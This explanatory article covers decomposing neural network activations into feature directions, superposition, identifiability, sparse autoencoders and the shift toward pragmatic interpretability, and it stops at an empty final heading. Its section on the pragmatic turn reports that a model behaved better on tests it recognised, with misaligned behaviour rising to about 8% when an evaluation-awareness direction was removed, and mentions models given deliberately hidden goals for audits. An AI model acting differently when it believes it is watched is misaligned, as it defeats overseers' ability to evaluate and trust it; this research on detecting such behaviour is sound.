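# Decomposing neural network activations into feature directions, and what makes a decomposition correct

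## What does it mean to write an activation vector as a sum of features?

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and outputs a new list. The list a layer outputs for a particular input is called its activation vector. In feature decomposition, researchers try to write these vectors as weighted sums of a fixed set of directions, each standing for one thing the network represents, such as a patch of fur in a photograph or the fact that a sentence is in French. Feature decomposition is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

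### Activations as unlabelled memory

A layer's activation vector of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. AlphaZero, a network that plays chess, outputs 256 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares after each block of layers, so each block represents a chess position as 64 vectors in a 256-dimensional space. A language model has a separate vector at each layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

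Almost all current language models are transformers, and researchers record activations from two main places in them: the residual stream and the neurons of the MLP blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines both. The residual stream is a running total that starts as a vector for the token itself. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and the output of an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The neurons are the hidden units inside the MLP block. They form a second vector, and the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron individually.

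Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, argued for splitting these vectors up by comparing a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. Someone reverse-engineering a program can't interpret the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent. Raw memory has no labels, so they must first work out which stretches of memory form one variable, and then what each variable means. Memory is also a very high-dimensional space, but programmers can understand it because they can reason about the variables one at a time. Olah concluded that reverse-engineering a network requires, in most cases, breaking its activations into pieces that can be understood independently.

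### The equation

Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, turned this into algebra. They assumed that each variable corresponds to a direction in activation space, written as a vector f_j of length one, and that the activation vector for input number i is a weighted sum of these feature directions:

a_i = c_i1 f_1 + c_i2 f_2 + … + c_ik f_k

The coefficient c_ij is the amount of feature j present in input i. In one example, the sum for a picture of a dog might include a direction for dog fur at one place in the picture, another for a grassy texture, another for part of a dog's nose, and others that people would find harder to name. Some researchers also add the same vector to the sum for every input, to account for the average activation.

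For n recorded activation vectors, we can write the n equations as one matrix equation, A ≈ CF. A is n × d, with one activation vector per row. C is n × k and holds the coefficients, where k is the number of features. F is k × d and holds the feature directions, one per row. The recording gives us only A, so C, F and k are unknown.

Hänni and colleagues describe how Thomas McGrath and co-workers took the activations of one AlphaZero block on 10,000 chess positions, which made A a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns. They looked for 36 features, so C was 640,000 × 36 and F was 36 × 256. To interpret a feature, they laid its 64 coefficients for one position over the chessboard. One of the 36 appeared to track the opponent's developed diagonal moves. The researchers chose 36 after trying a range of values. Even for a fixed k, many different pairs of C and F can have the same product.

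### Why not use single neurons?

A trivial decomposition treats each neuron as a feature, so F is the identity matrix and the coefficients are the recorded activations. If each neuron stood for one thing, this decomposition would solve the problem.

Some neurons respond to roughly one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, they generated images that activate the neuron strongly, and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts side by side. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a polysemantic neuron in a small language model, a transformer, that responds to academic citations, English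 dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons make it even harder to follow a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Recent results are more favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. About 200 MLP neurons accounted almost completely for subject-verb agreement, making the circuit as compact as those built from learned dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are learned sparse substitutes for an MLP block. Neurons were about as likely as transcoder units to have a single meaning when judged by the inputs that activate them most strongly, but did noticeably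 worse when judged over their whole range of activation. Neurons also failed to capture very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching unit of each kind and looked at the text that activated it most. The transcoder unit was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

So a label can describe a neuron's strongest activations fairly well and the rest poorly. In the residual stream, we can't count on even this partial description, because there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to mean anything.

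### The residual stream has no natural axes

The network applies a nonlinear function to each MLP neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the axes of such a space a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with them but doesn't guarantee it. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because every block reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. If we multiplied every vector in the stream by an invertible matrix M and built the inverse of M into every matrix that reads from the stream, the network would compute the same function in entirely different coordinates, so the function doesn't single out any set of axes.

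Trained transformers do not quite behave this way. Some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. To test whether the outliers are necessary, they trained new models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models performed just as well, and their residual streams had no outliers. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates used for the weights. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, gives a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and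 rotated back afterward. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. The outlier coordinates thus look like a side effect of training, and they offer little help in finding features.

### Two claims in one hypothesis

If features are not neurons, they might still be directions at some angle to the axes. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known early support came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The hypothesis requires the activation vector to be a linear function of the features, but the features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, as "dog" is of an image's pixels.

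*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the claim in the equation above, that activation vectors are weighted sums of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the further claim that a later layer or a researcher can read each coefficient back linearly, meaning that each feature j has a probe vector b_j whose dot product with a_i equals c_ij up to a small error.

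Each feature has a direction, which is scaled by the feature's coefficient and added into the activation vector, and a probe, whose dot product with the activation vector recovers that coefficient. The two need not point the same way. For example, suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0), the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), and a text has coefficient 2 for cat and 5 for happy. Its activation vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). The dot product with the cat direction gives 5 instead of 2, because the two directions overlap and the happy term adds 3. The probe (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the happy direction, gives the correct value, 5 − 3 = 2. For happy, the probe (0, 1.25) gives 5. Garg and colleagues show that accurate measurement requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the feature directions themselves can overlap heavily.

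We don't yet know how much of a real network fits the hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strongest version, in which every feature of a transformer language model has its own clean direction, is almost certainly false, although directions approximate some features well over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specified model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. This seems right, so the hypothesis is a working assumption to check case by case. It is especially doubtful for features that vary continuously, such as dates or angles.

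### More features than dimensions

The cat example had two features and two dimensions, and perfect probes existed. A layer with d dimensions can also store more than d features, which is called superposition. The directions of these features cannot all be perpendicular, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. Coefficients are never negative. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and replace any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU that many networks already apply.

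- If only the first feature is present, with coefficient t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU removes the two negative values and leaves t, 0 and 0, so the reading is exact.
- If the first two features are present, each with coefficient t, the dot products are t/2, t/2 and −t. The reading picks out the right features at half their true size.
- If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. No method of any kind can tell this input from one with no features at all.

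The arrangement works as long as features rarely occur together. This property is called sparsity, and it is plausible for language, since any one sentence mentions very few of the things it could mention. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear how far this applies to real networks.

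The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so larger spaces have room for far more features than a plane does. The number of dimensions needed depends on how one reads the features back. Suppose there are k features, of which at most s are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a classical result on recovering sparse signals shows that a number of dimensions of order s log(k/s) is enough. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need nearly s² log(k/s) dimensions, and that s² log k is enough. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of features present at once doubles the dimensions needed when any decoding method is allowed, and quadruples them for linear probes.

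Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since with more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. If two features that lie along two neurons are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet there are still only two feature directions and they remain perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features that never occur together and each predict a different next word. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron responds to one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it responds to two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

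### Few features or many?

A layer full of polysemantic neurons might therefore hold a modest number of features set at an angle to the axes, or a very large number packed together. Hänni and colleagues built their 2023 survey around this uncertainty, asking how one might reconstruct the features from a dataset of activation vectors alone, and whether those vectors are made of few features (k at most d) or many (k at least d).

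The two possibilities require different searches, but the goal in both is to find a set of directions with a property that the true features would have and an arbitrary set would almost certainly lack. If there are few features, the property is that a small number of directions can reproduce every recorded vector, which would be very unlikely if the hundreds of thousands of vectors were random. If there are many features, almost any d directions can reproduce the vectors, so the property is instead that each vector needs only a handful of nonzero coefficients. The survey's main tool for finding a dictionary with this property was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for the purpose.

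The paper does not settle which picture is closer to the truth, but it proposes experiments that might. It also sets a demanding standard by defining the correct decomposition as one that helps explain the network's computation, while the methods it reviews use recorded activations and leave out the weights.

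## What would make one decomposition the correct one?

Hänni and colleagues' standard, usefulness for understanding the network's computation, is one of six properties researchers commonly use to judge a decomposition. A decomposition can have one of these properties without the others.

| A decomposition is correct if… | How to check |
|---|---|
| its features match the sources that generated the data | Build data from known sources and compare |
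| repeated fits give the same features | Fit again from a different random start and compare |
| it gives the shortest description of the activations | Count the bits needed to transmit them |
| it follows the network's own computation | Trace or alter the features and watch the later layers |
| people can understand its features | Predict from a feature's label when it will be active |
| it serves a task | Compare it with other methods on that task |

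### Consistency and truth

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separately defines two things that are easy to confuse, agreement among repeated fits and agreement with the true sources. Its definitions cover any trained model that turns an input x into a list of numbers, which for a decomposition can be the coefficients. Training may have many equally good end points. Let f and g be the functions that two of them produce.

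- Statistical identifiability: for any two best-fitting solutions f and g, some simple transformation h makes h(g(x)) match f(x) to within a small error ε, for essentially every input x.
- Structural identifiability: the data come from unobserved true values u(x), and for every best-fitting solution f, some simple transformation h makes h(f(x)) match u(x) to within ε.

Researchers choose in advance which transformations count as simple. For a list of features, the obvious choices are reordering and changing signs, because nothing in the data determines which feature should come first.

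Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If one reordering brings f within ε of the truth, and another brings g within ε of it, the two reordered lists are within 2ε of each other. Undoing f's reordering in both lists doesn't change the distance between them, so some reordering of g is within 2ε of f.

A method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In an extreme case, treating each neuron as a feature gives the same dictionary on every run, no matter how the network stores its features. Disagreement between runs is more informative, because if there is one true set of features, at least one of two conflicting dictionaries must be wrong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries or coefficients.

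Showing that a consistent decomposition is also the true one requires extra assumptions about how the data were generated. In one theorem, Nelson and colleagues assume that the true sources are statistically independent and not normally distributed, and that the process turning sources into data roughly preserves distances. For example, sliding a white square across a black picture roughly preserves distances, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

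Checking structural identifiability directly requires knowing the sources, which usually means using artificial data. Nelson and colleagues also tried an indirect check on microscope images of cells. They did not know every source of variation, but they knew which cells had an edited gene and which laboratory plate each image came from. They applied independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions, to a large image model's representations. If the new directions separated biology from differences between plates, a classifier trained to spot edited cells on some plates should work better on others. It did for all six genes, and independent component analysis beat a random rotation each time. The gains were modest, typically from about 0.66 to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

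But these are sources of the images, and a network need not use every source that shaped its inputs. So even a decomposition that recovers the sources perfectly may differ from the variables the network computes with.

### The shortest description

Another way to judge a decomposition doesn't require a hidden ground truth. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats an SAE as a code for transmitting activation vectors, and prefers the code that needs the fewest bits. If a sender and a receiver both have the dictionary, the sender transmits only which features are active in each vector and how strongly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same count of bits to measure how concise an SAE's explanation of an activation vector is.

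Fewer active features usually means fewer bits, so sparsity is closely related to description length. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero coefficients for one activation vector. But a lower L0 doesn't always mean a shorter description, since picking one of k features takes log₂ k bits, which grows with the size of the dictionary. Suppose we gave each of the 640,000 AlphaZero vectors its own dictionary entry. Every vector would then have an L0 of 1 and a perfect reconstruction, and identifying its entry would take only about 19 bits, but the dictionary would just be a copy of the dataset. Counting the bits needed to send the dictionary rules out this solution, which would be ideal if we measured only L0.

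*Interpretability as Compression* adds a condition called independent additivity, meaning that we can interpret each feature separately and then add up the interpretations. Without a condition like this, the shortest code might be like a zip file, which is compact but can't be read in parts.

### Colours and shapes

Sparsity can favour combined features over the simpler ones that make them up. Suppose a layer represents objects that are either red or blue and either square or circular, and each activation vector is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. One dictionary contains red, blue, square and circle. Another contains red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, each pointing along the sum of its colour and shape directions. Both have four features and reproduce every vector exactly. The first needs two active features per object and the second needs only one, so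 a method that looks for the sparsest decomposition will pick the second.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, discuss an example with three colours and three shapes, which gives six separate features (one for each colour and shape) and nine composed ones (one for each combination). They argue that sparsity pushes larger SAEs, which have room for all nine, towards the composed features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a related theoretical reason: an SAE recovers very sparse, specialised features that don't overlap, such as "blue circle" and "blue square", more easily than a general "blue" feature that is active alongside each of them.

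Counting bits doesn't clearly identify the correct decomposition, because the shortest description depends on the code and on whether we include the bits needed to transmit the dictionary. Naming one of nine colour-shape combinations takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and so does naming one of three colours and then one of three shapes. A code that ignored this grouping and picked any two of the six features would need log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, so the combinations would give the shorter description. But with a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, a dictionary of combinations would have 10,000 directions to transmit, while one of separate colours and shapes would have 200.

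The preference for composed features also reverses when an input contains enough features of each kind. Suppose a layer represents which countries and sports a text mentions, and a text mentions three of each. With separate features for countries and sports, 3 + 3 = 6 are active. With one feature for every country-sport pair, active whenever both occur, 3 × 3 = 9 are active. In general, s countries and s sports activate 2s separate features or s² pair features, so pairs are sparser when s is 1, the two tie when s is 2, and separate features are sparser when s is 3 or more.

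We get nine pairs if we count a pair as active whenever both its members are present. If we drop that requirement and all the coefficients are equal, we can rebuild the vector from three pairs, matching each country to a different sport. This is the sparsest decomposition here but also the least meaningful, because there are six equally good ways to do the matching and none of them has anything to do with the text.

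### Features of the activations and features of the model

To see which features the network uses, we need to look at the next layer. In the example of the red and blue objects, suppose the next layer has four units, which respond to red, blue, square and circle. We can draw an arrow from each feature to every unit it affects. Separate features give four arrows, while composed features give eight because each unit responds to two of them. The red unit, for example, responds to both red squares and red circles.

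Now suppose the next layer instead has one unit for each combination. A ReLU unit can respond only to red squares, for example by adding the coefficients of red and square and subtracting 1. Composed features now give the simpler description, with four arrows instead of the eight that separate features need. The activation vectors and the L0 of each dictionary haven't changed, so sparsity can't determine which set of features the network uses.

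In the activations, red square minus red circle equals blue square minus blue circle. This equation holds with either version of the next layer, so it doesn't show that colour and shape are the real variables.

People therefore mean two different things by "features". Features of the activations are the directions that best explain the statistical structure of the recorded vectors, for instance by giving the shortest description of them. Features of the model are the directions along which the network's later computation is organised. One way to make the second meaning precise is to draw the arrows for the whole network and choose the decomposition that gives the simplest graph, with the fewest arrows and with separate clusters for separate jobs. This is close to what Hänni and colleagues meant by "correct".

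Nobody can search over every possible graph of a large network, so researchers more often change one feature's coefficient and check whether the output changes as we'd expect from its label. This test is useful because a feature can have a single clear meaning and help to reconstruct the activations without being a meaningful unit of cause and effect, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. But a successful intervention doesn't prove that we have found exactly the right direction, because pushing the activations along a direction close to the one the network uses will have almost the same effect.

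Whether people can understand a feature is a separate question. A person or a language model can describe the feature from examples of text that activate it, and someone else can check how well the description predicts its activity on new text. These ratings are slow to collect, and a training algorithm can't optimise them directly, so researchers often train for sparsity and hope the resulting features are understandable. They may well be, but an understandable feature may not match how the network represents things. For example, people can easily understand a "red square" feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

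### Does there need to be a single answer?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members can't be broken into smaller parts). They tested whether SAEs find a canonical set, using eight SAEs trained on the residual stream of the language model GPT-2 Small. The SAEs ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, which are the learned units of an SAE, each with its own direction.

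One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already had similar latents, so the same information was counted twice. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, predicted the effect well. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction.

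To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and found that many latents split into understandable parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The smaller dictionaries were incomplete and the larger ones weren't atomic, so making an SAE bigger did not solve both problems. The researchers don't know whether canonical units exist. They describe the choice of dictionary size as subjective, and recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

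This is arguably good enough. Someone checking whether a model recognises Einstein wants an Einstein latent, while someone studying how it handles nationality would rather have "Germany" as a separate part, and neither analysis is mistaken. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", we can still add the effects of the two latents to learn what redness does. We know which concepts the network represents, even if we have divided them differently.

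This works only if the dictionary contains the relevant concepts, and the missing latents in the smaller SAEs show that it may not. It also means no longer trying to describe the computation in its simplest form. With two colours and two shapes, the wrong choice only doubles the number of arrows, but with a hundred of each, a unit that responds to red would need arrows from a hundred latents.

### The pragmatic turn

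Some of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from looking for the correct decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead pick concrete problems that matter for safety and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

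Their reasons came largely from their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity, and they had found designs that scored better. But nobody knew how low the error had to be before an SAE was useful, so they couldn't tell how much the better scores mattered. Testing SAEs on tasks was more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on a few SAE latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget specific knowledge. But SAEs did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model. The team concluded that SAEs are good for open-ended discovery, but that someone who already knows what they are looking for will do better to build a dataset for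 it.

Their main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE latents did no better than this simple direction. The method was useful without anyone needing to know whether the direction was a true feature of the model.

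A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. The reasons include that newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems than it used to, and that the company increasingly has to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour.

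An earlier Anthropic method describes activations in text instead of as a sum of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a written description, and another to turn the description back into the vector. They judged the result mainly by whether it helped in audits. On a benchmark where an AI agent had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

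*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post replying to the DeepMind team, objects that a focus on task success will displace understanding. It argues that interpretability methods must compete with methods that skip the extra work of looking inside the model, so the ones that perform best will be kept whether or not they teach anyone how the network operates. The post's example is Anthropic's use of a model to write descriptions of activations. We can't trace which part of an activation vector produced a given phrase, and the descriptions can contain made-up details. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that important science mostly comes from open-ended curiosity and that its uses are hard to foresee.

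Nanda and colleagues accept part of this. They think some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work, and they don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time. They also point out that a proxy task can test understanding, as when researchers try to uncover a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. This seems a good answer to the worry about understanding in general, but it doesn't settle which decomposition is correct, because two quite different sets of features might do equally well on the same task.

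### What about the raw neurons?

If a decomposition only has to contain the right information, and we can work out the network's real structure afterwards from what later layers do, then there is no need to train a dictionary, because an MLP layer's raw neurons already qualify. They reproduce the layer's activation vectors with no error, which SAEs don't achieve, and every feature direction in the layer is a weighted combination of neuron axes. But we would still have to work out which combinations the network uses, which was supposed to be the dictionary's job.

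The natural reply is that a decomposition should be understandable, and neurons aren't. We learn very little from a list of raw activations, but we learn something from a list that includes "red square", even if the network uses red and square separately.

How well this reply works depends on how unreadable neurons are. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its neurons are fairly sparse without any dictionary. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a neuron's description, another model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated the neuron from random text. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, their colleague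 Cammarata goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its natural parts and don't need to be untangled first.

These results, like Shabalin and Piotrowski's, are strongest for a neuron's most extreme activations, and Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with a single function depends on the cutoff for weak activations. For MLP layers, researchers therefore now have to show that a learned dictionary adds something to the neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, so anyone who wants interpretable parts there has to choose a decomposition and needs a reason to prefer it to others.

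## Why do the same activations fit many decompositions, and what can single one out?

Suppose we have found coefficients C and directions F whose product reproduces every recorded vector. Take any invertible k × k matrix R, with inverse R⁻¹. Then

CF = (CR)(R⁻¹F)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. CR is a new table of coefficients, R⁻¹F is a new set of directions, and together they fit the recording exactly as well as the old ones. For the 36 AlphaZero features, R contains 1,296 numbers, and almost any choice of them gives another fit with the same error. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the directions are right.

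Some choices of R are harmless. Hillar and Sommer (2011) point out in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that we can always reorder the features, or double a direction and halve its coefficients, without changing the product. If we fix the length of every direction at one, the only harmless changes left are to order and sign. Every other R mixes features together. To rule out the mixtures, a method has to assume that the true directions or coefficients have some property that mixing would destroy.

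With more features than dimensions, the coefficients can be ambiguous even if we know the directions. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves the activation vector unchanged.

### Two features in a plane

The earlier example, with "cat" in direction (1, 0) and "happy" in direction (0.6, 0.8), shows how different assumptions can single out a decomposition. In a plane, any two directions that aren't parallel can reproduce every vector. Suppose the two coefficients vary independently from text to text, each with variance 1. The first coordinate of the activation vector then has variance 1 + 0.6² = 1.36, the second has variance 0.8² = 0.64, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

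Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. Here the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and the corresponding directions are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. Neither is a feature direction, because the first points along the sum of the cat and happy directions, about 27 degrees from each, and the second points along their difference.

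More data would not help, because two uncorrelated features along the principal directions, with variances 1.6 and 0.4, would produce the same covariance matrix. PCA chooses between these explanations by assuming that features are perpendicular. If they are, and their coefficients are uncorrelated with different variances, the principal directions are the feature directions. If two of the variances are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane of those two features fits equally well. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all be perpendicular.

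### Independence and nonnegativity

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows features to overlap, but requires their coefficients to be statistically independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. We can first rescale the activations along the two principal directions so that the variance along each is 1. This moves the cat direction to (0.71, 0.71) and the happy direction to (0.71, −0.71). They are now perpendicular, so we only need to find the right rotation.

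If the coefficients are normally distributed, the rescaled points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so we can't tell from the data which rotation is right. With other distributions, the data can help identify it. For example, if most texts contain at most one of the two features, the two rescaled coordinates are usually equal or opposite. Either one then nearly determines the size of the other, so they aren't independent, and the principal directions must be the wrong choice. In general, ICA can identify up to d linearly independent features if their coefficients are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed. It loses this guarantee when features tend to occur together, as "football" and "goalkeeper" do.

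Another option is to assume that coefficients are never negative. Every vector then lies in the wedge between the cat and happy directions. If some texts contain only cat and others only happy, their vectors lie on the two edges of the wedge. Researchers call data separable when every feature appears alone at least once. In this example, the edges of the narrowest wedge around separable data are the feature directions.

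Requiring nonnegative coefficients doesn't single out one decomposition. The coordinate axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a wider wedge that also contains every data vector, so they can reproduce the data without negative coefficients. Choosing the narrowest wedge fails if the data aren't separable. If happy never appears without at least as much cat, the narrowest wedge runs from (1, 0) to (2, 1)/√5, and its second edge is a mixture of cat and happy. A third feature that pointed between cat and happy would never be an edge, however often it appeared alone.

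### Sparsity

Suppose that each feature is active in 5% of texts, independently of the other. About 90% of the activation vectors are zero, 9.5% contain one feature, and 0.25% contain both. So 97% of the nonzero vectors lie along either the cat direction or the happy direction. The average L0 is 0.1 with these two directions as the dictionary, but 0.195 with the principal directions, because almost every nonzero vector needs both principal directions. A search for sparse coefficients therefore finds the true features, even though they overlap. The argument also applies when there are more feature directions than dimensions.

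If inputs usually contain several features at once, few activation vectors lie on any single feature's line, but we can still find the line where two planes intersect. Activations from texts with only the cat and happy features fill part of one plane, and those from texts with only the cat and French features fill part of another. If the three feature directions are linearly independent, the two planes meet only in the cat line. Sparse methods therefore need features to occur in varied combinations.

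Hillar and Sommer turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that at most s of the k features are active in any input, and that no two different lists of coefficients with at most s nonzero entries give the same activation vector (the spark condition). Given enough activation vectors from every combination of s features, any dictionary of k directions that reproduces them with at most s active per vector must match the true features, up to order and scale.

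The theorem requires s + 1 randomly drawn vectors from every combination of s active features, so the total can be enormous. With ten features active two at a time, it requires three vectors from each of the 45 pairs, or 135 in all. The SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* had 4,096 latents with 40 active at a time, which would require about 10⁹⁸ vectors, but they were trained on 512 million. Fewer vectors than the theorem requires may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

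*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that a decomposition can be unique even if some combinations of features never occur. It is enough that each feature is the only one shared by all the combinations it appears in, and that every feature appears in the same number of combinations. For example, suppose nine features are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, and only the three rows and three columns occur as combinations. Each feature is the only one its row and column share, so these six combinations can replace all 84 possible sets of three. The proof still requires many vectors from each combination, in this case more than 168.

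The theorem also covers noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most a constant times the noise. The dictionary can also be slightly too large. In the grid example, a dictionary of ten directions instead of nine is still guaranteed to include at least eight of the true ones. But the theorem is hard to apply to a large dictionary because checking the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

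### The restricted isometry property

The spark condition requires different sparse lists of coefficients to give different vectors, but the difference may be tiny. The restricted isometry property requires a clear gap. Write c for a list of k coefficients, so that cF is the weighted sum of the feature directions. F has the property at order s, with distortion δ, if

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖cF‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

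for every c with at most s nonzero entries. Here ‖c‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and ‖cF‖² is the squared length of the resulting vector. If the directions were perpendicular, the two would be equal by Pythagoras's theorem. The property therefore means that any s directions behave almost as though they were perpendicular, even if there are far too many directions for all of them to be.

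In the example with cat and happy, the coefficients (1, 1) give the vector (1.6, 0.8). Its squared length is 3.2, which is 1.6 times the 2 we would get from perpendicular directions. The coefficients (1, −1) give (0.4, −0.8), whose squared length is 0.8, or 0.4 times 2. These ratios are the most extreme possible, so δ is 0.6.

The property makes coefficients unique. Suppose two lists of coefficients, each with at most s nonzero entries, give the same vector. Their difference has at most 2s nonzero entries and gives the zero vector. If F has the property at order 2s with δ below 1, the difference must be all zeros, so the two lists are the same.

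A somewhat smaller δ also makes the coefficients easy to find. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of mathematical problems, gives the sharp version of a classical theorem. If δ at order 2s is below 1/√2 (about 0.71), then the true coefficient list has the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that reproduce the vector. A computer can find it efficiently, without trying every combination of features. But as Levine notes, the theorem assumes that we already know the dictionary.

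### One dictionary, two readings

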